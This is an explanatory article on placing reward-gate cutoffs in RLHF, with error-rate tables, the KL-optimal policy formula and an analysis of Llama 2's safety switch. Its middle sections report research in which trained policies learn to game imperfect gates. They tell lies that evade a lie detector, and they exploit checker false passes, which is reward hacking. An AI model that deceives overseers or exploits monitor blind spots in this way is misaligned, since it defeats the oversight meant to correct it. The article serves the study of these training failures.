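# Where to place a reward gate relative to the gating model's decision boundary

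## What is a reward gate, and how does its cutoff differ from the gating model's decision boundary?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model by scoring the text it writes. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Another model, the *reward model*, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. At each training step, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a whole response usually gets a single reward, which is at best a proxy for what people want. A policy can therefore raise its reward in ways nobody intended.

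One number becomes awkward when designers want two things at once, say responses that are helpful and also safe. If they simply add a helpfulness score to a safety score, enough helpfulness makes up for a dangerous answer. A *reward gate* removes that exchange. A *gating model*, which may be a classifier, a reward model or a language model acting as judge, gives each response y a score s(y), and the response earns its main reward only if the score reaches a *cutoff* τ:

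r(y) = R_main(y) if s(y) ≥ τ

r(y) = r_low if s(y) < τ

R_main(y) is the main reward, such as a helpfulness score, and r_low is a low value, often zero. A higher s(y) means a safer or better response. Many safety classifiers output the probability of harm instead, which can be subtracted from 1 to get s(y). Designers can also give failing responses a different reward instead of r_low, as Meta did for Llama 2 by switching between a safety and a helpfulness reward model.

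The simplest gate pays a flat 1 for passing. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used one in an experiment with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. A response to a harmful prompt earned 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. (Their paper reserves the word "gate" for a rule that sends unsure verdicts to a stronger judge, which is a different device.)

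In *H²R* (2026), a correct answer to a mathematics problem earned between 0.6 and 1, depending on a score for the working, and a wrong answer earned 0 however good the working looked. Replacing this hard gate with a soft one lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.65% to 41.30%, and removing the gate lowered it to 39.13%. The share of wrong answers with a high score for working rose from 0.0% with the hard gate to 18.7% with the soft one and 34.2% with none. This gate needs no cutoff because it uses a yes-or-no correctness label. Placing a cutoff becomes a problem when the gating model returns a graded score that must be divided into pass and fail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) avoids a cutoff by scoring safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and combining them so that the reward is zero at zero safety and high only when both scores are high.

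### The nominal boundary, the cutoff and the true line

A classifier usually computes an unbounded number, the *logit*, and converts it to a probability p between 0 and 1. The logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.5 has logit 0, 0.8 has logit 1.39 and 0.2 has logit −1.39. The content filter described in *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) produces one raw number for the word "safe" and another for "unsafe". The logit for safe is the first minus the second.

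Training on labelled examples sets the point where the gating model favours neither label. If p is the probability the model gives to "acceptable", the usual loss is −ln p when the label is "acceptable" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "unacceptable". The two losses are equal, at about 0.69, when p = 0.5. This point, which corresponds to a logit of 0, is the *nominal boundary*.

Reward models trained on comparisons have no built-in decision boundary. As Lambert explains, their loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, add that these scores have meaning only within a single prompt. Gating on such a model therefore requires a further step that ties its scores to labels. Otherwise, a cutoff at zero is arbitrary.

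The cutoff, by contrast, is the designer's choice. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, call it "a decision parameter, not a model parameter", and changing it requires no retraining. They regard 0.5 as suitable when both classes are about equally common and both kinds of error are about equally serious, and as rarely optimal otherwise. The *safety margin* is how much stricter the cutoff is than the nominal boundary. Wang and Li offer flagging thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the probability that a text is unsafe. If scores are reversed so that higher means safer, these become cutoffs of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, with margins of +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The unit of a margin must be stated, because equal steps in probability are unequal steps in logits. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.85 to the logit, and going from 0.79 to 0.99 adds about 3.3.

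The *true line* separates outputs that people would accept from outputs they would not. The gating model only approximates this line from labels, and the approximation can be off in either direction.

All three can differ in a toxicity classifier. Perspective API returns the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. The service will run until the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for website comment sections, rejects a comment by default if its toxicity exceeds 0.8. The plugin is a moderation filter and trains nothing, but it applies its cutoff as a gate would. If a comment's score is one minus its toxicity, the nominal boundary is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.2, a safety margin of −0.3. Suppose a comment calling another reader an idiot scores 0.35. The classifier labels it toxic,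 but the plugin lets it through. Suppose also that a politely worded sneer at immigrants scores 0.7. It clears both the nominal boundary and the cutoff, though many readers would still want it removed. If readers would tolerate the first comment and reject the second, no cutoff can sort both correctly, because the second has the higher score.

People also disagree about where the true line runs. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants labelled 53% of comments "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic and 8% very or extremely toxic, and 85% of the comments drew some form of disagreement. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, allows for such disagreement with a "controversial" label, which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. Lee and colleagues counted "controversial" content as safe to restrict their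 measurements to clear harm. The true line is therefore partly a decision too, so a designer should check whose labels were used before attributing an error to the gating model.

### Counting the errors

Suppose people have labelled 200 outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, and a gating model has scored each one. The numbers are invented but plausible for a decent classifier.

| Score s(y) | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
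|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 70 | 4 | 74 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| All | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Put the cutoff at the nominal boundary, 0.5. The gate passes 100 acceptable and 16 unacceptable outputs and blocks the other 84. Each of the 16 is a *false pass*, and each of the 20 acceptable outputs among the blocked is a *false block*. The standard rates follow:

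- *Precision* is the acceptable share of what passes: 100 / 116 = 0.86.
- *Recall*, also called the *true positive rate*, is the share of acceptable outputs that pass: 100 / 120 = 0.83.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of unacceptable outputs that pass: 16 / 80 = 0.20.

These definitions treat "acceptable" as the positive class because the gate rewards acceptable outputs. Most papers on safety classifiers treat "unsafe" as positive instead. In their terms, the same gate has a recall of 64 / 80 = 0.80 (the share of unsafe outputs it catches) and a precision of 64 / 84 = 0.76. A "high-recall" safety filter therefore passes few of the unsafe outputs, but its recall does not measure how many good outputs it lets through.

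It is also better to count the rates directly at the cutoff in use, because on a finite set they jump whenever the cutoff crosses a scored output. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines published results for filters that compare texts by similarity, where the code had interpolated between neighbouring thresholds. One filter had a reported false positive rate of 0.50 at a threshold of 0.5, but direct counting gave 23 out of 1,500, or about 0.015.

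Moving the cutoff over the 200 outputs gives this:

| Cutoff τ | False passes | False blocks | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

*Tightening* the gate means moving down this table. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 12 false passes and adds 30 false blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, but the change does not make the classifier any better at telling acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. One measure of that ability is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. In the first table, this probability is about 0.88 whatever the value of τ (counting two outputs in the same band as a tie).

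*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off at scale. Its classifier sends human experts the satellite radar images that seem to contain a certain type of ocean wave. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.80 cut false passes from 26,472 to 6,193 and increased precision from 0.192 to 0.464, but recall fell from 0.963 to 0.818. Pinelo and colleagues describe the gain as "a redistribution of errors along a fixed curve, not a lift of it". To get further, they had to improve the model, and the first change that helped was training on a wider variety of negative examples.

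### Rates measured on outputs that stay put

Their study also shows that a classifier's precision can fall when the mix of inputs changes. The original classifier had a precision of 0.794 on a test set with equal numbers of wave and non-wave images, but 0.192 in service, where only about one image in twenty contained a wave. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within a single class, so a change in the mix alone doesn't affect them. If the gate at τ = 0.5 from the table keeps its recall of 0.83 and its false positive rate of 0.20 but receives 10 acceptable and 190 unacceptable outputs, it passes about 8 acceptable and 38 unacceptable ones, and its precision drops from 0.86 to 0.18. A policy could produce such a mix early in training when answering prompts designed to elicit harm.

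In reinforcement learning, the outputs keep changing in response to the gate. A response that passes earns the main reward whether or not people would accept it, so training can make false passes more common. This shifts the mix of acceptable and unacceptable responses. If the scores within each class also shift, the false positive rate changes too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation, where a policy keeps improving on the reward model while getting worse by human standards, to outputs drifting away from those the reward model was trained on. Lee and colleagues conclude that scoring a fixed set of outputs cannot detect a failure that appears only under optimisation.

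A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may not show how well it will train a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared ways of predicting which reward model would train the best policy. Accuracy on RewardBench2, an outside benchmark, was a much worse predictor than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts, and it correlated negatively with the training result. One possible reason, from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), is that two judges with the same average error can push a policy in different directions if their mistakes fall on different responses.

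Drift does not always ruin a reward, though. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge's verdicts on 25,600 of the policy's own answers to mathematics problems with the answer key, and the gap between reward and correctness stayed stable. This is modest evidence about gates, because one company tested its own judge over 100 training steps, with a graded reward and no gate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking score distributions and rejection rates during training, along with responses that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks.

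Designers can also limit how far the policy drifts. The usual tool is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the policy's own starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average, over responses y that the policy itself samples, of ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y). A response that has become much more likely than it was at the start adds a large positive term.

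Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses to some prompt pass a gate that gives a reward of 1 or 0, and training could raise that to 50% without changing the proportions among the passing responses or among the blocked ones. The divergence would be 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99), or about 1.61, and the average reward would rise by 0.49. With β = 1, the penalty (β times the divergence) exceeds the gain in reward. With β = 0.001, the value in the main experiments of both Lee and colleagues and Agnihotri and Kapoor, the penalty is about 0.0016, which is negligible if it is applied per whole response, as it is here. The penalty equals the gain at a β of about 0.30. The penalty is the same whether the responses that now pass are acceptable or false passes.

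## How does the cutoff decide which outputs the policy moves towards?

The reward determines which outputs the policy moves towards, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves. The best possible policy under this penalty has an exact formula, and putting a gated reward into it shows which outputs become more likely at each cutoff position.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π0(y) be the reference model's probability of giving response y (the π_ref of the KL penalty), and let R(y) be the reward that y earns once the gate has acted. The policy that maximises average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π0) is

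π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π0(y) × exp(R(y) / β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output, derives this with a Lagrange multiplier. Adding a little probability to y changes the objective at a rate of R(y) − β(ln(π(y) / π0(y)) + 1). If the rate differed between two responses, moving probability to the one with the higher rate would improve the objective, so the rate must be the same for all responses at the optimum. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*, so maximising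 the penalised reward is the same task as matching π*.

Comparing two responses a and b removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π0(a) / π0(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

The gating model's score affects the policy only through the reward R, so with a cutoff of 0.8, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 have the same effect. The policy moves most towards outputs that pass the gate and earn a high main reward. It moves towards an unacceptable output that passes by mistake as much as towards an acceptable one with the same main reward.

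A response's probability rises only if its reward R(y) exceeds β ln Z, a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to high-reward responses. False passes with high rewards raise this threshold, so acceptable outputs can become less likely even though they pass and receive a positive reward.

The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training continues until it reaches the best one. Neither is true of a real language model, so π* is a better guide to which way training moves the policy than to where a particular run will end.

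### A worked example with four groups

Suppose the main reward measures helpfulness, and the bad (unacceptable) outputs are more helpful than the good ones, as a complete answer to a dangerous question might be. Good outputs earn 1. Bad outputs earn 2 if they pass the gate and −1 if it blocks them. The table divides the reference model's outputs into four groups, with invented shares and scores. Its last four columns give each group's share under π*.

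| Group | Score | Starting share | β = 0.5, cutoff 0.5 | β = 0.5, cutoff 0.8 | β = 0.25, cutoff 0.5 | β = 0.25, cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 80% | 64% | 91% | 20% | 59% |
| Borderline bad | 0.7 | 5% | 30% | 0.1% | 67% | under 0.01% |
| Obvious bad | 0.1 | 14% | 0.2% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Confident misses | 0.95 | 1% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 41% |

At β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a group's starting share by exp(2) = 7.4, a reward of 2 by exp(4) = 54.6 and a reward of −1 by exp(−2) = 0.14. With the cutoff at 0.5, the products for the four groups are 5.91, 2.73, 0.02 and 0.55. Dividing each by their total, 9.21, gives the shares in the table. Average reward rises from 0.78 to 1.35 while the share of good outputs falls from 80% to 64%, so a designer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

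Raising the cutoff to 0.8 changes only the reward of the borderline bad outputs, which now earn −1 and almost disappear. The good outputs rise to 91%. The confident misses still pass, and their share rises from 6% to 8% because the borderline bad outputs now make up less of the total. The ratio of confident misses to good outputs stays at about 9 to 100, since neither group's reward has changed.

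Tightening the cutoff removes the false passes that score between the old cutoff and the new one but leaves those above the new cutoff. In this example, that is a large improvement at β = 0.5, where bad outputs fall from 36% to 9% of the total. Tightening is much less worthwhile at β = 0.25, where bad outputs fall from 80% to 41% but nearly all that remain are confident misses, a group that made up 1% of outputs before training.

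No cutoff solves this, because the confident misses score higher than the good outputs. A cutoff of 0.96 would block both. If the blocked good outputs also earned −1, all four groups would earn the same reward, so π* would again be the reference model and 20% of its outputs would be bad.

The strength of the penalty therefore matters as much as the cutoff once some false passes lie beyond the cutoff's reach. Confident misses overtake good outputs when exp(1/β) exceeds 80, the ratio of their starting shares, which happens below a β of about 0.23. A designer can also weaken the penalty without touching β. Some training schemes periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this at a given β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. Two rounds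 at β = 0.5 would take the confident misses from 1% to 8% and then to 41%. (In that paper's experiments the resets and the lower β did match on the reward model's own reward, but the resets gave a clearly higher true reward, which the formula does not explain.)

### A lie detector as the gate

The rewards of 2, 1 and −1 come from an experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). The experiment used SOLiD, a labelling scheme in which a lie detector determines who reviews each training response. Cheap labellers, who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, judge the responses that the detector passes, and expensive labellers, who prefer the truth, judge those it flags. The scheme saves money, but a policy can still earn the most reward by telling lies that the detector misses.

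Their dataset, DolusChat, holds about 65,000 simulated conversations written by commercial language models. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to under-age users, and the company's finance chief asks about rumours of a problem. The truthful answer describes the fault and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive only when the earlier conversation directly contradicts it.

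The detector is a logistic regression on the language model's internal activations, trained on 5% of the data. It returns the probability that a response is a lie, so the score s(y) is one minus that probability. Their true positive rate, or catch rate, is the share of lies that the detector flags. They varied the catch rate from about 35% to 99.8% by letting the detector wrongly flag from 0 to 25% of truthful responses.

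These cutoffs are far from the nominal boundary. Flagging only responses with a lie probability above 0.999, a cutoff of 0.001 on s(y), gives a safety margin of −0.499 in probability and −6.9 in logits. Although this gate is much laxer than one at the nominal boundary, it still caught about 80% of lies, because the detector gave most of the dataset's lies a probability very close to 1.

The labellers were simulated by a random rule that picked the preferred response in each pair, with odds set by the difference in reward. A lie that passed the detector had a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a caught lie −1. The rule therefore picked a passed lie over a truthful response 73% of the time and a caught lie over a truthful response about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for caught lies, but their rewards give 12%.) The 58,500 labelled pairs were used to train a reward model, and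 the policy learned from that model's scores, so the gate shaped the policy only indirectly. A truthful response had a reward of 1 whether or not the detector flagged it, so false blocks carried no penalty in training. This set-up therefore favours strict cutoffs more than most gates would.

Most runs trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that beat the group's average reward. Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o judge the trained policies' answers. Over 85% of answers were deceptive when the catch rate was below about 75%. The policy lied in 93% of its answers at a 57% catch rate and in 8% at a 95% catch rate, compared with about 22% before this training. The 75% threshold is imprecise, since an appendix gives a figure nearer 60% for the same kind of reward model.

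Either way, the catch rate was too high for lying in general to earn more than telling the truth. A lie picked at random from the dataset has an average reward of 2 − 3t, where t is the catch rate, and this exceeds the truth's reward of 1 only when t is below one third. At 57% the average lie earned 0.29, so a policy that could not tell which lies would pass should have been honest. The GRPO policy instead produced the kinds of lie that the detector let through, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that its answers evaded the training detector almost every time.

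The KL optimum does not predict the honest policies at high catch rates. These runs used β = 0.1, and a passing lie earns one more point of reward than the truth, so π* multiplies its probability relative to the truth by exp(10), or about 22,000. Even if only one reference answer in a thousand were a passing lie and the rest were truthful, π* would lie about 96% of the time. Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty to the reward model, which was trained on too few passing lies to learn that they earned a high reward. Roughly 25,000 of the labelled lies passed at a 57% catch rate, compared with only about 2,900 at 95%.

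They tested this with a second reward model that learned directly from the true rewards and so needed fewer examples. It recognised about 70% of passing lies at a catch rate near 60%, about 35% at a catch rate of 88%, and almost none near 100%. Policies trained on it became honest only above a catch rate of about 75%, so a better reward model made the gate less safe at a given cutoff. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to a gate that acts directly on the reward during training, because such a gate rewards every passing bad output the policy happens to produce, however rare those outputs were in any dataset.

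Cundy and Gleave doubt that recognition alone explains the jump, since deception rose from about 25% to 90% as the catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, while recognition rose only from 35% to 55%. The exponential in π* may explain part of the difference. At β = 0.1, raising the reward that the model assigns to a passing lie by 0.3 multiplies the odds of the lie over the truth by about 20.

The effect of the KL coefficient β depended on the cutoff, as in the four-group example. At a catch rate of about 70%, deception fell towards zero as β increased, and below a β of 0.05 about 90% of responses were lies that passed the detector. At a catch rate of about 91%, β made much less difference, so the KL penalty was partly responsible for keeping the policy honest under the laxer gate. At a β of 0.001, the answers also degenerated into a single template with a few words changed to suit the question.

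Unlike GRPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses and never samples from the policy. DPO policies trained on the same labels were deceptive less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates, and 15% of the time at a rate of 82%. Their deception rose gradually as the catch rate fell, and changing β had no significant effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that GRPO finds the passing lies because it samples eight answers to each question and compares their scores, whereas DPO trains on one pair per question and mostly learns how often labellers prefer lies overall. If so, the amount of exploration matters as well as the cutoff, because the policy moves towards a false pass only if it comes up in training.

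Cundy and Gleave compared the detector's scores for 100 answers from each of three policies with its scores for the dataset's truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. Answers from the policy trained at a 95% catch rate scored much like the truthful ones. Nearly all the answers from the policy trained at a 57% catch rate passed the training cutoff, but many scored well below the truthful answers. A stricter cutoff could therefore still have caught them, though it would also have blocked more truthful answers.

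This fits a gate that gives no extra reward for clearing the cutoff by a wide margin. Once a lie passes, its reward does not depend on whether it scores like a truthful answer, so π* gives the most probability to the passing lies that were already most likely. Designers can use the remaining gap to detect the problem by monitoring the policy with a second, stricter cutoff that is kept out of training, but the gap probably would not survive if that cutoff later became the gate. The method worked less well on the DPO policy. Its scores were also lower than those of the dataset's truthful answers, but 85% of its answers were true, so a stricter cutoff would have blocked many truthful answers along with the lies.

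**Larger models.** Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at 0.15, so that models of different sizes could move equally far. At a 99% catch rate, the share of answers that were lies and escaped a fixed detector fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. (The fixed detector used the lax 0.999 boundary, so some of these lies might not have passed the gate used in training.)

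They also found two predictors of a deceptive policy: how strongly the reward model preferred passing lies to honest answers, and how often the reference model already told such lies. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. These predictors are the two factors, R and π0, in the formula for π*. A cutoff changes R, and a designer can also lower the starting share of false passes before applying the gate.

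Cundy and Gleave's evidence comes from one dataset, models of at most 8 billion parameters and simulated labellers with fixed preferences. The follow-up tests larger models but keeps the dataset and the simulated labellers. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the dataset, DolusChat, somewhat contrived because a reader can always spot the lie from the conversation. Every comparison is between a truthful answer and a deceptive one, so the data don't measure whether one honest answer is better than another. The exact catch rate at which a policy turns deceptive probably depends on all of these conditions. The direction of the effect is better supported, because Hollinsworth and colleagues found it across two model families.

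### Gates that pay every passing output the same

In Cundy and Gleave's work, lies that passed the gate earned more reward than the truth. The formula gives a milder result when the reward is 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. The probabilities of all passing outputs are then multiplied by the same factor, so these outputs keep their starting proportions. As β shrinks, π* approaches the reference model with the blocked outputs removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. For the four groups above, the filtered model would have 93% good outputs, 6% borderline bad ones and 1% confident misses at a cutoff of 0.5, and 99% good outputs and 1% confident misses at 0.8. By this calculation, the growth of the confident misses to 41% came almost entirely from the extra point of main reward.

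Dymetman points out that a language model cannot usually match the filtered model exactly, and that as β shrinks the objective puts more weight on the share of outputs that pass than on their variety. His example has five possible outputs, three of which pass. One policy passes 93% of the time and roughly keeps the reference model's proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output that the reference model chose 18% of the time. At small β, the second policy scores better on the objective, even though its favoured output could be a false pass. The single template that Cundy and Gleave saw at their lowest β looks like the same kind of concentration.

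False passes can also spread at the expense of acceptable outputs that earn exactly the same. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, without a KL penalty. Let g_F, g_G and g_N be the directions in the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of false passes, of good responses and of blocked responses, and let q be the share of false passes among everything that passes. That share grows exactly when

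(g_F − g_G) · (g_G − g_N) + q × ‖g_F − g_G‖² > 0

The product on the left is positive when the changes that favour good responses over blocked ones also favour false passes over good responses. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. The squared term is never negative and grows with q, so false passes tend to become easier to reinforce as they become more common. The formula for π* has no such term because it lets each response's probability move independently, but a language model's parameters tie similar responses together.

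They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits by given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose ending was right and whose beginning was wrong, so a copied hint passed the checker but was incorrect (a false pass). Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on an equal mix of correct answers and false passes. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The filtered model would have kept correct answers and false passes in their original proportions. Using true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%.

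The size of the accepted region predicts this behaviour poorly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with a closeness cutoff: the checker also accepted wrong answers within a set relative error of the right one. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every answer earned the reward, so the models had little left to learn from, and their true accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with an exact checker.

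Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted region by keeping only the near-misses on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start but trained worse models, especially with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They suggest that a one-sided region teaches the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Raising a cutoff would instead remove the worst near-misses on both sides, but the remaining false passes can still be lopsided, as the confident misses in the four-group example show.

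Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar view from 58 studies of imperfect checkers. Random errors mostly slow learning, because they multiply the learning signal by one minus the false pass rate minus the false block rate. For the 200 labelled outputs in the earlier example, this factor is 0.47 at a cutoff of 0.2, 0.63 at 0.5 and 0.53 at 0.8. If a gate's errors were random, the policy would learn fastest with the cutoff at the nominal boundary of 0.5, and tightening it to 0.8 would only slow training. But a gating model's errors depend on what the response contains, so a policy can learn to reproduce them. Gupta and Joshi find that such errors can make training plateau or collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low.

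## What does Llama 2's switch at 0.15 reward on each side?

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of dialogue models with up to 70 billion parameters, and published the reward gate used to train them, including its cutoff and error rates. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which were kept separate because the two aims can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but would still be unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also separates the two, using a helpfulness model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a safety model built on an 8-billion-parameter one. Because each response gets two scores, the designer needs a rule for choosing which one to use.

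### The formula, step by step

Let R_s(y) be the safety score of a response y and R_h(y) its helpfulness score. Both lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Meta combined them like this:

R_c(y) = R_s(y) if the prompt carries a safety tag, or if R_s(y) < 0.15

R_c(y) = R_h(y) otherwise

The policy was then trained to maximise the average of

whiten(logit(R_c(y))) − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw unsafe responses. On those prompts the reward is always the safety score, so the 0.15 cutoff matters only on untagged prompts, where it catches unsafe answers to questions that looked harmless. A response that falls below the cutoff there gets its own low safety score as its reward, whereas a simpler gate would give every such response the same r_low.

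The logit then turns the score back into the unbounded number that the reward model computed, so a small gain near either end of the scale raises the reward more than the same gain in the middle.

Whitening normally subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, usually over a training batch, which here held 512 responses. Three responses with logits of −1.82, −2.94 and 2.20 would become −0.44, −0.95 and 1.38 if they made up the whole batch. This keeps their order and relative spacing, but makes each reward depend on the other responses in the batch. Meta whitened the logits for stability and to keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. If a batch mixes tagged and untagged prompts, whitening also pools safety logits with helpfulness logits, treating one unit as equal in both.

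Meta set the penalty weight β to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones. If one response's whitened reward is 1 higher than another's, which is one standard deviation, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 multiplies its odds over the other by exp(100). The penalty therefore barely limited the policy that training was moving toward. The length of training probably limited the policy more. Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

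### Rewards just below and just above the cutoff

On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 fails the gate, and its reward before whitening is logit(0.14) = −1.82. A second response scores 0.16 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, so it passes and gets logit(0.9) = 2.20. A third also passes with 0.16 for safety, but it scores only 0.05 for helpfulness and gets logit(0.05) = −2.94, a lower reward than the response that failed.

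A response just below the safety cutoff gets a reward of about −1.73, the logit of 0.15, while one just above it gets the logit of its helpfulness score. Crossing the cutoff therefore raises the reward only if the helpfulness score is above about 0.15. Above the cutoff, the safety score no longer affects the reward, so an answer with a safety score of 0.99 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 still gets −2.94.

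On a harmless question this ordering does little damage, since a useless answer deserves a low reward and the response at 0.14 may be a false block anyway. It matters more when a dangerous prompt was not tagged and the right answer is a refusal. Touvron and colleagues report scores of 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness for one refusal, given to a user who wants to sell customers cars that don't run. Without a tag, that refusal would earn −1.39, only slightly above −1.73. A curter refusal could earn less than an unsafe answer that the gate had blocked.

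Giving every blocked response the same reward, below anything the helpfulness model can return, would remove the inversion, but also the incentive to make blocked responses safer. Under Meta's rule, a blocked response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than one with 0.01 (−1.82 against −4.60), which still pushes the policy towards safety when every response it samples is blocked.

Another example from the Llama 2 paper shows how much depends on the tag. Touvron and colleagues trained versions of the model on different shares of their safety data and asked each for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The safety and helpfulness scores below are theirs, and the last three columns are calculated from those scores. The rewards are before whitening.

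| Share of safety data | Response | R_s | R_h | Reward, untagged | Reward, tagged | R_s × R_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Insults, with a disclaimer | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 | 0.03 |
| 10% | Insults, with a disclaimer | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.52 | 0.12 |
| 25% | Declines, then offers mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 2.31 | 0.44 |
| 50% | Declines, suggests gentler humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.36 | 2.75 | 0.39 |
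| 100% | Declines, suggests gentler humour | 0.93 | 0.38 | −0.49 | 2.59 | 0.35 |

The highest-reward response is the set of insults that scored 0.18 if the prompt is untagged, and a refusal if it is tagged. The two sets of insults are similar (one compares a face to the shape of the earth, the other counts wrinkles), but they fall on opposite sides of 0.15, so their rewards differ by 3.6 on an untagged prompt.

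### How many unsafe responses the cutoff stops

Touvron and colleagues report that the 0.15 cutoff has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for unsafe responses on Meta's safety test set. Out of 100 unsafe responses, the gate catches 55. Those 55 are 89% of everything it catches, so it also catches about 7 safe responses. The other 45 unsafe responses would be scored for helpfulness if their prompts had no tag.

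The paper also allows a rough estimate of the false block rate. In 18% of the pairs in Meta's safety data, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe. In 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. So 44% of the responses were unsafe, or about 127 safe responses for every 100 unsafe ones. If the test set had the same mix, the gate blocked about 5% of the safe responses.

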